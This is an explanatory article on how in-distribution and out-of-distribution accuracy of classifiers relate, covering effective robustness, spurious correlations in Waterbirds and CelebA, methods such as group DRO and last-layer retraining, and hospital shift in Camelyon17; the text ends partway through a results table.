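# When out-of-distribution accuracy stops tracking in-distribution accuracy

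## In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and the trend that usually links them

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. If the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, this is in-distribution (ID) accuracy. If they come from a changed source, such as another hospital or a later year, it is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the change of source is called a distribution shift. Across many datasets, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, so regularly that researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line". On other datasets the link is weak or absent, and on some, models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

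Suppose a supermarket scale uses a camera to recognise fruit, so that customers need not look up a code. The manufacturer photographs fruit in one shop, trains the software on most of the photos and tests it on the rest. Accuracy on the test photos is in-distribution (ID) accuracy. A second shop, with yellower lamps and customers who bag their fruit before weighing it, then buys the scale. Accuracy on photos from this shop is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is what the second shop cares about. But the manufacturer has only the ID accuracy when it decides which version of the software to ship, and it wants to know whether ID accuracy can stand in for OOD accuracy.

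### One point per model

Measuring the trend requires many models, because a single model gives only one pair of accuracies. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) laid out the usual three-step procedure in *Accuracy on the Line*. Researchers first train many models on data from one source, varying factors such as the architecture, amount of training data, optimizer and random seed. They then test each model on held-out data from the training source and on data from the changed source. Finally, they plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

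The number of models needed to estimate the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy depends on the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the number at which one more model would change the correlation by less than 1%. They needed 610 models for a set of tumour slides and 1,010 for a set of photos of everyday objects.

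Most of these plots use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is the point on a bell curve with a share *a* of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the top end, so going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.36, while going from 50% to 60% is a step of only 0.25. This fits the common experience that the last few points are the hardest to gain. Some researchers use the logit scale, which has much the same effect.

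Two statistics summarise how tightly the points follow a line. Pearson's correlation, *r*, runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for. With one predictor and an ordinary straight-line fit, R² is *r* squared, so an *r* of 0.9 and an *r* of −0.9 both give an R² of 0.81. R² therefore doesn't show whether OOD accuracy rises or falls as ID accuracy increases. Neither statistic measures how much accuracy the models lose in the shift, since the points can lie on a perfect line even when OOD accuracy is far below ID accuracy.

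Thresholds also differ between papers. Salaudeen and colleagues count any *r* above 0.3 as accuracy on the line and any *r* below −0.3 as its inverse. This is lenient, because an *r* of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variation unexplained.

### The regular trend

The first clear linear trends between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy came from an attempt to recreate existing test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two widely used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photos in a thousand classes). They used the same image sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Every model still lost accuracy on the new test sets, between 3 and 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet.

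The ranking, however, hardly changed. AlexNet, an early deep network, came 64th on both the old and the new ImageNet test, with 56.5% and 44.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell by only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell by 12.5. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 more points on the new one. Recht and colleagues fitted that line to raw percentages. A different scale helps because the line, extended downwards, predicts 0% on the new test for a model that scores 43% on the old one, although random guessing among ten classes gets about 10%.

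Miller and colleagues then asked how far the regularity extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, ran 100,000 test-set evaluations, and included shifts much larger than a re-collected test set. A selection of their results, with R² computed on the probit scale:

| Training data | OOD test data | What changed | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | test set collected again | 0.995 | 1,060 |
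| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | pictures taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | artificial fog over the images | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | test set collected again | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS, later years | satellite images from 2016–2018 instead of 2002–2013 | 0.984 | 162 |

In FMoW-WILDS, models classify satellite images, and a model's OOD score is its accuracy in the world region where it does worst. A linear trend that tight on such a strict measure is more impressive than another one on CIFAR-10.

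The linear trend also held across different kinds of models and amounts of training. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression, which are far older than deep learning, fell on the same line as modern networks. Models that were stopped early in training, or trained on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, had lower accuracy on both distributions but stayed on the line. Earlier theory gave no reason to expect this. It bounded the gap between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions, but allowed almost any pattern of points within that bound. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) attributes the trends to mild shifts combined with the fact that a weaker model rarely gets right what a stronger one gets wrong.

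OOD scores are still usually lower than ID scores. Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to the trend from the start, including Camelyon17, a set of tumour slides from several hospitals, and CIFAR-10 images with added noise.

The trend persists in newer models. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually worsening conditions, again found that ID and OOD accuracy were correlated. For language models, *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared losses (a measure of prediction error) across datasets, using more than 6,000 saved model states. The losses on one dataset followed those on another along a smooth curve. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, but changing the architecture, for instance from Llama to the very different Mamba, hardly did. This finding is related to accuracy on the line but not the same, because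 the study compared general text with specific tasks rather than matched ID and OOD test sets. The link between ID and OOD performance is now so familiar that *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models on several OOD test sets, treats it as trivial and removes the effect of ID performance before comparing anything else.

### Effective robustness

The trend line lets us distinguish higher accuracy on the new data from greater robustness. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% after the shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

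Their remedy is effective robustness, the distance of a model above the usual trend:

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Here β is the OOD accuracy that the fitted line predicts from a model's ID accuracy. Suppose the line predicts 68% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% ID accuracy, and 80% for a model with 90% ID accuracy. If the first model's actual OOD accuracy is 75% and the second's is 76%, their effective robustness is +7 and −4 points, respectively. A model on the line has an effective robustness of 0, however accurate it is.

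Among the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, few were far above the line on re-collected or differently collected photos. The main outliers were trained on much more data, but even they were only slightly above it. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was slightly below it. Increasing model size alone does not raise a model above the line either. Within one family of image models, *CNS-Bench* found a negative correlation (−0.358) between model size and OOD accuracy once ID accuracy was held fixed, so the bigger models' better OOD scores came from their better ID scores.

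High effective robustness alone is no reason to pick a model. Taori and colleagues also tested models hardened against tiny deliberate changes to an image. On a test of neighbouring video frames, these models were 6.7 points above the line on average, yet the hardened ResNet-50 networks had OOD accuracy 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version. They were above the line because their in-distribution accuracy had fallen so far that the OOD accuracy expected from it was lower still. Miller and colleagues note that a CIFAR-10 model also rises above the probit line if it classifies some fraction of the images at random, even though its accuracy falls on both tests.

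The measure also depends on what counts as ID. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) plots models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images, and finds that each group needs its own line. Comparing both groups to the ImageNet line alone would confuse differences in robustness with differences in training data.

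### What can change in a shift

Write *x* for the input (a photo), *y* for the label (the fruit), and *p* for how often each occurs. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, sorts shifts by which part of this changes:

- In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x), the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. The second shop's yellow lamps alter the photos, but a given photo still shows the same fruit.
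- In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. More customers buy apples in autumn, and the apples look as they always did.
- In concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. One shop files round Asian pears under pears, the other under apples. Michel's own example is a pair of professional translators with slightly different conventions.
- In subpopulation shift, the data is a mixture of groups and only their proportions change. Both shops sell loose and bagged fruit, but bags are rare in one and common in the other.

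Real shifts seldom keep to one of these, and a new hospital may bring different scanners and sicker patients at once.

A second distinction is between core and spurious features of the input. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the input into core features x_c, for which p(x_c|y) is the same before and after the shift, and spurious features x_s, for which p(x_s|y) changes. Suppose the first shop hands out paper bags at the apple stand and plastic bags at the pear stand. The shape of the fruit is a core feature, while the bag is a spurious one because another shop may swap the two kinds of bag.

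A spurious feature can still be useful. In the first shop the bag does predict the fruit, and a model that uses it scores higher there. Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, modelled this with majority groups, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and minority groups, in which it does not. Very large models did well on the majority and poorly on the minority. How poorly they did on the minority depended on how large the majority was in the training data and how clearly the spurious feature showed up there compared with the core one.

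### Five patterns

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, plotted OOD against ID accuracy for 172 pairs of datasets, using more than 31,000 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They found a clear rising line for only some of the pairs and sorted the plots into four shapes. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, added a fifth shape.

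Out-of-distribution accuracy usually rises with in-distribution accuracy, as it does for models trained on clip art and tested on sketches. When this trend holds, one can simply choose the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy.

A vertical line means that the models have nearly the same ID accuracy, often close to 100%, and very different OOD accuracy. ID accuracy then cannot show which models will do well OOD, so choosing one requires other information, such as some data from the new source. The usual explanation is underspecification, meaning that the training data and objective do not determine which of several equally accurate solutions a model learns. Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of the networks looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. They argue that this counts against another explanation, that the ID test is too easy to tell strong networks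 from weak ones, because the same strong networks should then do best after every shift.

When the trend is a low horizontal line, models vary in ID accuracy but all do badly on the new data. Models trained on infographics and tested on quick doodles show this pattern. Choosing among them makes little difference, and doing better requires different training data or a different method.

Some plots show no clear trend. In those cases, the model with the best ID accuracy may also do well on the new data, but its ID score is little evidence that it will.

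When the line falls, ID and OOD accuracy are inversely correlated, so choosing models by ID accuracy favors those with lower OOD accuracy. The fruit scale shows how this can happen. Suppose the bag matches the fruit in 95% of photos in the first shop and 5% in the second, and a model that uses only shape is right 90% of the time in both. A model that uses only the bag scores 95% in the first shop and 5% in the second. A model that uses the bag for a random fifth of its decisions, and shape for the rest, scores 91% and 73%. Relying more on the bag raises accuracy a little in the first shop and lowers it a lot in the second. The usual training objective, empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes only the average error on the training set. Teney and colleagues call it misspecified in cases like this because its best ID solution is not its best OOD solution.

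Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose, and concluded that maximizing ID accuracy was still a good strategy for OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues did find such declines on real datasets, and attributed their absence from the earlier work to the choice of models. They argued that trying many architectures does not guarantee models that behave differently, and that pooling models in one plot can hide a decline that is visible when each model is followed through its training. If they are right, the pattern in a plot depends on which models researchers trained as well as on the two datasets, so a large survey that finds no decline is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it seems.

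## Waterbirds: average accuracy rises while the worst group falls

Waterbirds, a set of bird photos with artificial backgrounds, is one of the most common tests of whether an image classifier relies on the scenery instead of the object. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut the birds out of photos in CUB, an older collection that includes a pixel-precise outline of every bird, and pasted them onto an ocean or lake (water) or a bamboo or broadleaf forest (land). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. This method let them decide how often each kind of bird appears in front of each kind of background. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious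 one.

In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Crossing the two kinds of bird with the two backgrounds gives four groups of very unequal size. The sizes of the two middle groups here follow from the 95/5 split:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
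| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

Unlike the training set, the validation set (1,199 images) and the test set (5,794 images) have half of each kind of bird on land and half on water. The split is even because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. The background therefore carries no information about the kind of bird in these images. Some later descriptions differ from this original construction. Teney and colleagues, for example, write that the test set reverses the correlation between bird and background, which would be a more severe shift than removing it.

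The usual OOD score on Waterbirds is worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four group accuracies. For ID accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues average the four group accuracies, weighting each by the group's share of the training set. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, barely affects this average. A model that misclassified every bird in that group and got everything else right would have an average accuracy of 98.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

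### When relying on the background costs accuracy

Suppose the shape of the bird leads to the right answer 80% of the time, both before and after the shift, and the background leads to the right answer 95% of the time in training. A model follows the background on a random share *p* of the images and the shape on the rest. Its ID accuracy is then 80 + 15*p* percent. Its OOD accuracy depends on how often the background is still right after the shift:

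| Share *p* | ID accuracy | OOD, background right 5% | OOD, background right 50% | OOD, background right 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 42.5 | 65 | 82.5 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 50 | 85 |
| OOD change per ID point | | −5 | −2 | +0.33 |

If the shape predicts the label correctly with probability *c*, and the background does so with probability *b* before the shift and *b′* after it, then OOD accuracy changes by (*b′* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*) points for each point of ID accuracy gained. When *b* is larger than *c*, as it is here, the sign depends only on whether the background still predicts the label better than the shape does after the shift. With the 85% shift, the background is spurious by the usual definition because its relation to the label has weakened. But relying on it still improves OOD accuracy, so OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. A benchmark with such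 a shift cannot identify models that rely on the background.

For overall accuracy, the Waterbirds test set corresponds to the 50% column. Worst-group accuracy is a harsher measure because the background is always wrong in the two mismatched groups. The model's accuracy there is 80 − 80*p* percent, which falls 5.3 points for each point gained in ID accuracy. Worst-group accuracy on this balanced test set therefore falls slightly faster than overall accuracy does under the 5% reversal.

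Real networks also differ in how well they recognise birds. Suppose two models both follow the background half the time, but one has a shape accuracy of 80% and the other 90%. Under the 5% shift, the first scores 87.5% ID and 42.5% OOD, while the second scores higher on both, with 92.5% and 47.5%. A plot of many networks mixes differences in shape accuracy with differences in reliance on the background, and the direction of its trend depends on which dominates.

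### What trained networks do

Sagawa and colleagues first used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group test accuracy was only 60.0%. It had fitted the rare training images without learning enough from them to classify new ones reliably.

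They also trained two ERM networks that could not fit the training set so closely. One had a strong penalty on large weights and reached 95.7% average and 21.3% worst-group accuracy. The other stopped after one pass through the training data (one epoch) and reached 93.8% and 6.7%. Across these two networks and the earlier one, worst-group accuracy rose with average accuracy. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that average accuracy on Waterbirds can rise without lowering worst-group accuracy.

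Teney and colleagues did find a trend of lower worst-group accuracy at higher ID accuracy. They adapted a pretrained ResNet-50 either by fine-tuning, which continues to train all the weights, or by linear probing, which trains only a new last layer on fixed features. They repeated every run with 10 random seeds and plotted the model from every epoch, whereas most studies plot only the final one. The plots for both methods contain inverse patterns.

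This is good evidence that the trade-off occurs on Waterbirds, but weaker evidence about its size, because the plots don't include correlation coefficients. They also pool ERM with resampling, which makes the groups equal in size in the training data, and selective mixup, which blends chosen pairs of training images. Resampling shifts the training objective towards the small groups, so part of the decline may come from differences between methods rather than from ordinary training.

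The same study tested CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Its spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group, such as women or Muslims. With a small fine-tuned language model, ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy usually peaked at different epochs. With linear probing, the best model by one measure was close to the best by the other.

A curve that falls and then rises could account for both sets of Waterbirds results. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 ERM models on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, training time and other settings. They plotted accuracy on the minority, where the spurious feature misleads, against accuracy on the majority, where it helps. On Waterbirds and two other datasets with spurious features, the points lay along a pronounced curve, which they call a "moon shape".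 As majority accuracy rises, minority accuracy first falls and then rises too.

Their standard setup makes it easy to work out what this means for ID and OOD accuracy. The training distribution is 90% majority and 10% minority, and the OOD test set is half and half:

ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Suppose minority accuracy falls by *s* points for each point that majority accuracy rises. ID accuracy then changes by 0.9 − 0.1*s* points and OOD accuracy by 0.5 − 0.5*s* points. For any *s* between 1 and 9, ID accuracy rises while OOD accuracy falls. If *s* is below 1, both rise, so a positive trend between ID and OOD accuracy can hide a loss for the minority.

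The three ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues would fit the rising part of such a curve, and the decline that Teney and colleagues found would fit the falling part. This is a guess, because neither team placed its models on one.

The models do not have to fall on a curve. Liang and colleagues point out that one can combine two trained models by flipping a biased coin to decide which one classifies each image. Varying the bias gives every point on the straight line between the two models. The model in the worked example above, which follows the background at random, behaves this way. The networks Liang and colleagues trained lay well away from such lines.

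To check whether the spurious correlation causes the bend, they built a dataset from CIFAR-10 photos of birds, planes, horses and cars. The task was to tell things that fly from things that stay on land, and the spurious feature was whether the object was an animal or a vehicle. They changed only how strongly this feature correlated with the label, keeping the number of images, the size of each class and the numbers of animals and vehicles constant. The stronger the correlation, the more the curve bent. Among the original datasets, the curve stayed bent on the probit scale for the three with spurious features, but straightened for the three with rare subgroups and no spurious feature, in line with the usual linear trend.

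### Methods that raise worst-group accuracy

ERM minimizes average loss, so a group with 1.2% of the images has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the average loss of whichever group is worst off:

min over θ of max over *g* of E[ loss(θ; *x*, *y*) | group *g* ]

Here θ is the network's weights and *g* is one of the groups. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues also keeps an importance score for each group. At each step it draws an example from some group, raises that group's score more when the loss is higher, and rescales all the scores to sum to 1. It then updates the network by an amount proportional to the group's score. This adds less than 5% to the running time but requires a group label for every training image.

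With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. It left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 41.1% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which the model has to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. The smallest CelebA group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Group DRO didn't help on CelebA because the network could already fit nearly every training image. When the loss is close to zero in every group, the average and worst-group objectives no longer differ.

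The remedy was to stop the network from fitting every training example. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its default. With ERM, errors were then concentrated in the small groups, and worst-group accuracy was 35.7% in training and 21.3% on the test set. With group DRO, it was 97.5% in training and 84.6% on the test set. On CelebA, also with a strong penalty, worst-group test accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ERM.

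Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training and test. The smallest Waterbirds group lost 15.4 points, and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant tuned on validation data. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

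Group rebalancing is simpler than group DRO because its group weights are fixed in advance, whereas group DRO changes them with the losses. Training draws from each group equally often, so a given photo of a waterbird on land comes up about 62 times as often as a given photo of a landbird on land. The two methods performed similarly on Waterbirds but very differently on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are the spurious feature because they are common in contradictions. Rebalancing lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because the network fit the rarest group extremely well and the other groups less well. Group DRO raised it to 77.7%.

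*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a cheaper method, also known as deep feature reweighting. It starts from the finding that an ERM network learns features of both the bird and the background, and locates the problem in how the last layer combines them. The method has three steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
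2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a much smaller dataset in which all groups are equally large.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared all of these methods in a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, for which they trained more than 10,000 models. Here are their results next to those of Sagawa and colleagues, as average accuracy / worst-group accuracy in percent:

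| Method | Waterbirds (Sagawa and colleagues) | Waterbirds (Yang and colleagues) | CelebA (Sagawa and colleagues) | CelebA (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0 / 63.7 | 84.1 / 69.1 | 94.9 / 47.8 | 95.1 / 62.6 |
| Group rebalancing | 95.1 / 88.0 | 91.8 / 86.9 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 91.9 / 89.7 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 88.8 / 78.6 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 91.4 / 89.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | – | 92.3 / 91.0 | – | 91.9 / 90.4 |

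In the first Waterbirds column, the methods with better worst-group accuracy have lower average accuracy, while in the second they have higher average accuracy. The columns differ because the two studies compute the average differently. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training shares, which gives an ID accuracy. Yang and colleagues average over all test images, and in half of those the background doesn't match the bird, so their average is an OOD accuracy. Someone who read only their Waterbirds figures would conclude that improving worst-group accuracy doesn't lower average accuracy. On CelebA, where the test set couldn't be balanced by making composite images of blond men, average accuracy falls as worst-group accuracy rises in both studies.

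Switching from ERM to group DRO on Waterbirds is worthwhile if the rare groups matter. In Sagawa and colleagues' results, the switch lowers ID accuracy by 3.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points.

The weak result for group DRO in the second column probably has to do with tuning. Yang and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the batch size and the method's own step size, but not the weight penalty, which Sagawa and colleagues found the method depends on. The form of rebalancing matters too. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for weighting the loss by group size, while resampling, which is closer to what Sagawa and colleagues did, reached only 77.7% on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, so their figures are best cases.

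### Beyond Waterbirds

Waterbirds is an extreme case. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the spurious feature and the label are associated in each training set, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). Waterbirds scored 0.67, CelebA 0.11 and CivilComments 0.02. A method that works on Waterbirds has been shown to handle one very strong, very visible spurious feature, and most datasets are different.

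The worst-group gains were smaller on CivilComments, where the largest was 8.8 points, compared with 21.9 on Waterbirds. ERM had an average accuracy of 85.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%. The corresponding figures were 83.3% and 69.6% for last-layer retraining, 81.8% and 70.6% for group DRO, and 82.5% and 72.5% for rebalancing. Higher worst-group accuracy again came with a lower average.

Developers need group labels to reach these figures. Without them, Yang and colleagues could balance only the classes. Last-layer retraining still reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, but it dropped from 90.4% to 73.7% on CelebA. Accuracy probably held up on Waterbirds because the method retrains on validation images. Unlike most developers' validation sets, the one in Waterbirds already has backgrounds balanced within each class, so group labels add little.

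Yang and colleagues also sorted the datasets by the main problem in each and examined which part of the network caused the errors. Where the problem was a spurious correlation, as in Waterbirds, rebalancing the training of only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while rebalancing the training of the earlier layers lowered it by 0.3. Where some attributes were rare, rebalancing the last layer brought no gain, and rebalancing the earlier layers brought 1.1 points. Neither helped where the test set contained attributes that were missing from the training data.

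Retraining only the last layer may not be enough, even for spurious correlations. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that a network can discard important attributes before its last layer, and that reweighting the last-layer features cannot recover them. They trained a new classifier on selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

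Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-class precision. A class's precision is the share of images assigned to it that belong to it. On CelebA, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.4% but lowered worst-class precision from 76.4% to 63.2%. The retrained model missed fewer members of the rare group but wrongly assigned more images to that group's class. Yang and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, which seems too strong, since in their own results the same method raised precision on Waterbirds from 60.7% to 77.5%.

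### Larger pretrained models and recent methods

Better pretraining might make these methods unnecessary. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the vision transformer ViT-B from several starting points. With ERM alone, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet images, 69.9% after 14 million, and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram images. They conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining data helps.

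Their results for CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, don't fit this conclusion. The same type of network reached only 40.4% after CLIP training on 400 million image-caption pairs, and 39.6% after training on 2.3 billion. Last-layer retraining raised these figures to 78.2% and 75.5%, so the fine-tuned CLIP networks contained usable information about the birds. The amount of pretraining data evidently matters less than the kind of data and the training method. With all of these starting points, ERM stayed below the 91% that a ResNet-50 reached with group labels.

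Recent work has looked for ways to make networks robust without group labels. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* tested the size of the steps in training, which every developer has to choose anyway. Larger steps made networks rely less on spurious features across a range of datasets, and the study includes Waterbirds and CelebA. The paper traces the effect to the rare images in which the spurious feature misleads. With large steps, the network gets some of these images wrong with high confidence, and these confident errors appear to be important in reducing its reliance on the spurious feature.

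In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) introduce MARLA, a method that corrects a network already trained with ERM. MARLA runs the network on held-out data and gives more weight to examples where the network assigned a low probability to the correct label. It then finds the few directions in the network's features along which these examples vary most, and learns a small correction to the output that acts only along them. Without any group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets in a comparison with 24 other methods, and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. On CelebA it had the best worst-group accuracy with an average accuracy of 95.2%, about the same as ERM's in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. If that holds up, the loss of average accuracy on CelebA came partly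 from the earlier methods rather than the dataset. The comparison uses ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model from 2018, for text, so it is weak evidence about the much larger models now in use.

Gourabathina and colleagues also prove a limit on methods that depend on known groups. Suppose a developer runs group DRO but leaves one group off the list. For at least one choice of the missing group, either ERM was already an optimal solution for the listed groups, or some optimal solution for them has a higher loss on the missing group than ERM has. High accuracy in the worst listed group therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy in an unlisted one, though the proof doesn't imply that every omission does harm.

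## Camelyon17: tumour slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a set of breast cancer slides from five Dutch hospitals. Its distribution shift arose naturally because each hospital prepares and scans tissue differently, whereas Sagawa and colleagues constructed the shift in Waterbirds. Models with the same ID accuracy on Camelyon17 can differ by more than 40 percentage points in accuracy on slides from a new hospital.

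When breast cancer spreads, it often reaches nearby lymph nodes first, so pathologists search thin slices of the nodes for tumour cells. A scan of one slide measures about 10,000 by 20,000 pixels. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, reduced the scans to a quarter of their width and height and cut them into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The model has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour. The split is by hospital:

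| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | the same three | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | a fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | a fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. Half of the patches from each hospital contain tumour, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The benchmark has few slides because it needs outlines of the tumours. Of the original competition's 1,000 slides, the organisers outlined tumours on only ten per hospital, according to CAMELYON17's *Downloading the data set*.

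The ID validation set is unusually easy here. Its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap by two thirds of their area. So many validation patches probably share most of their pixels with a training patch. Patches from a new patient at one of the three training hospitals would be a harder test.

### How slides differ between hospitals

Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories dye it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The resulting colours depend on the dyes and the procedure, which vary between laboratories. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), sample images from Utrecht are markedly more purple than images of the same kind of tissue from Radboud, a university hospital in Nijmegen.

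Hospitals also use different scanners. For Camelyon16, Camelyon17's predecessor, Radboud used a 3DHistech scanner at 0.24 micrometres per pixel and Utrecht used a Hamamatsu scanner at 0.23, according to *Head and Neck Cancer Detection in Digitized Whole-Slide Histology*. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* lists a third make, Philips, for the combined collection. Surgical technique and laboratory protocols also vary, and some hospitals treat older or sicker patients, but Koh and colleagues name staining as the main source of variation in this dataset.

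Each hospital contributes as many tumour patches as normal ones, so recognising the hospital does not help a network predict the label. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the training images. The problem on Camelyon17 must come from cues that separate tumour from normal tissue at the training hospitals but not at the new one.

Suppose tumour tissue looks more purple than normal tissue from the same hospital because its nuclei are crowded. A network could then classify every patch above a certain level of purple as tumour. If the fifth hospital's slides are more purple throughout, their normal tissue also exceeds that level, so the network classifies nearly every patch as tumour and its accuracy falls towards 50%. This cue is hypothetical, but it would explain why varying the stain during training helps so much in the results below.

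### Equal ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy

Miller and colleagues trained many kinds of networks on Camelyon17, along with simpler models that use random image features. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. They then changed the training in several ways to find out where the spread came from:

| Training | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten seeds |
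|---|---|---|
| From scratch, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best ID validation accuracy | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best OOD validation accuracy | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With colour augmentation | 0.77 | 0.95 |

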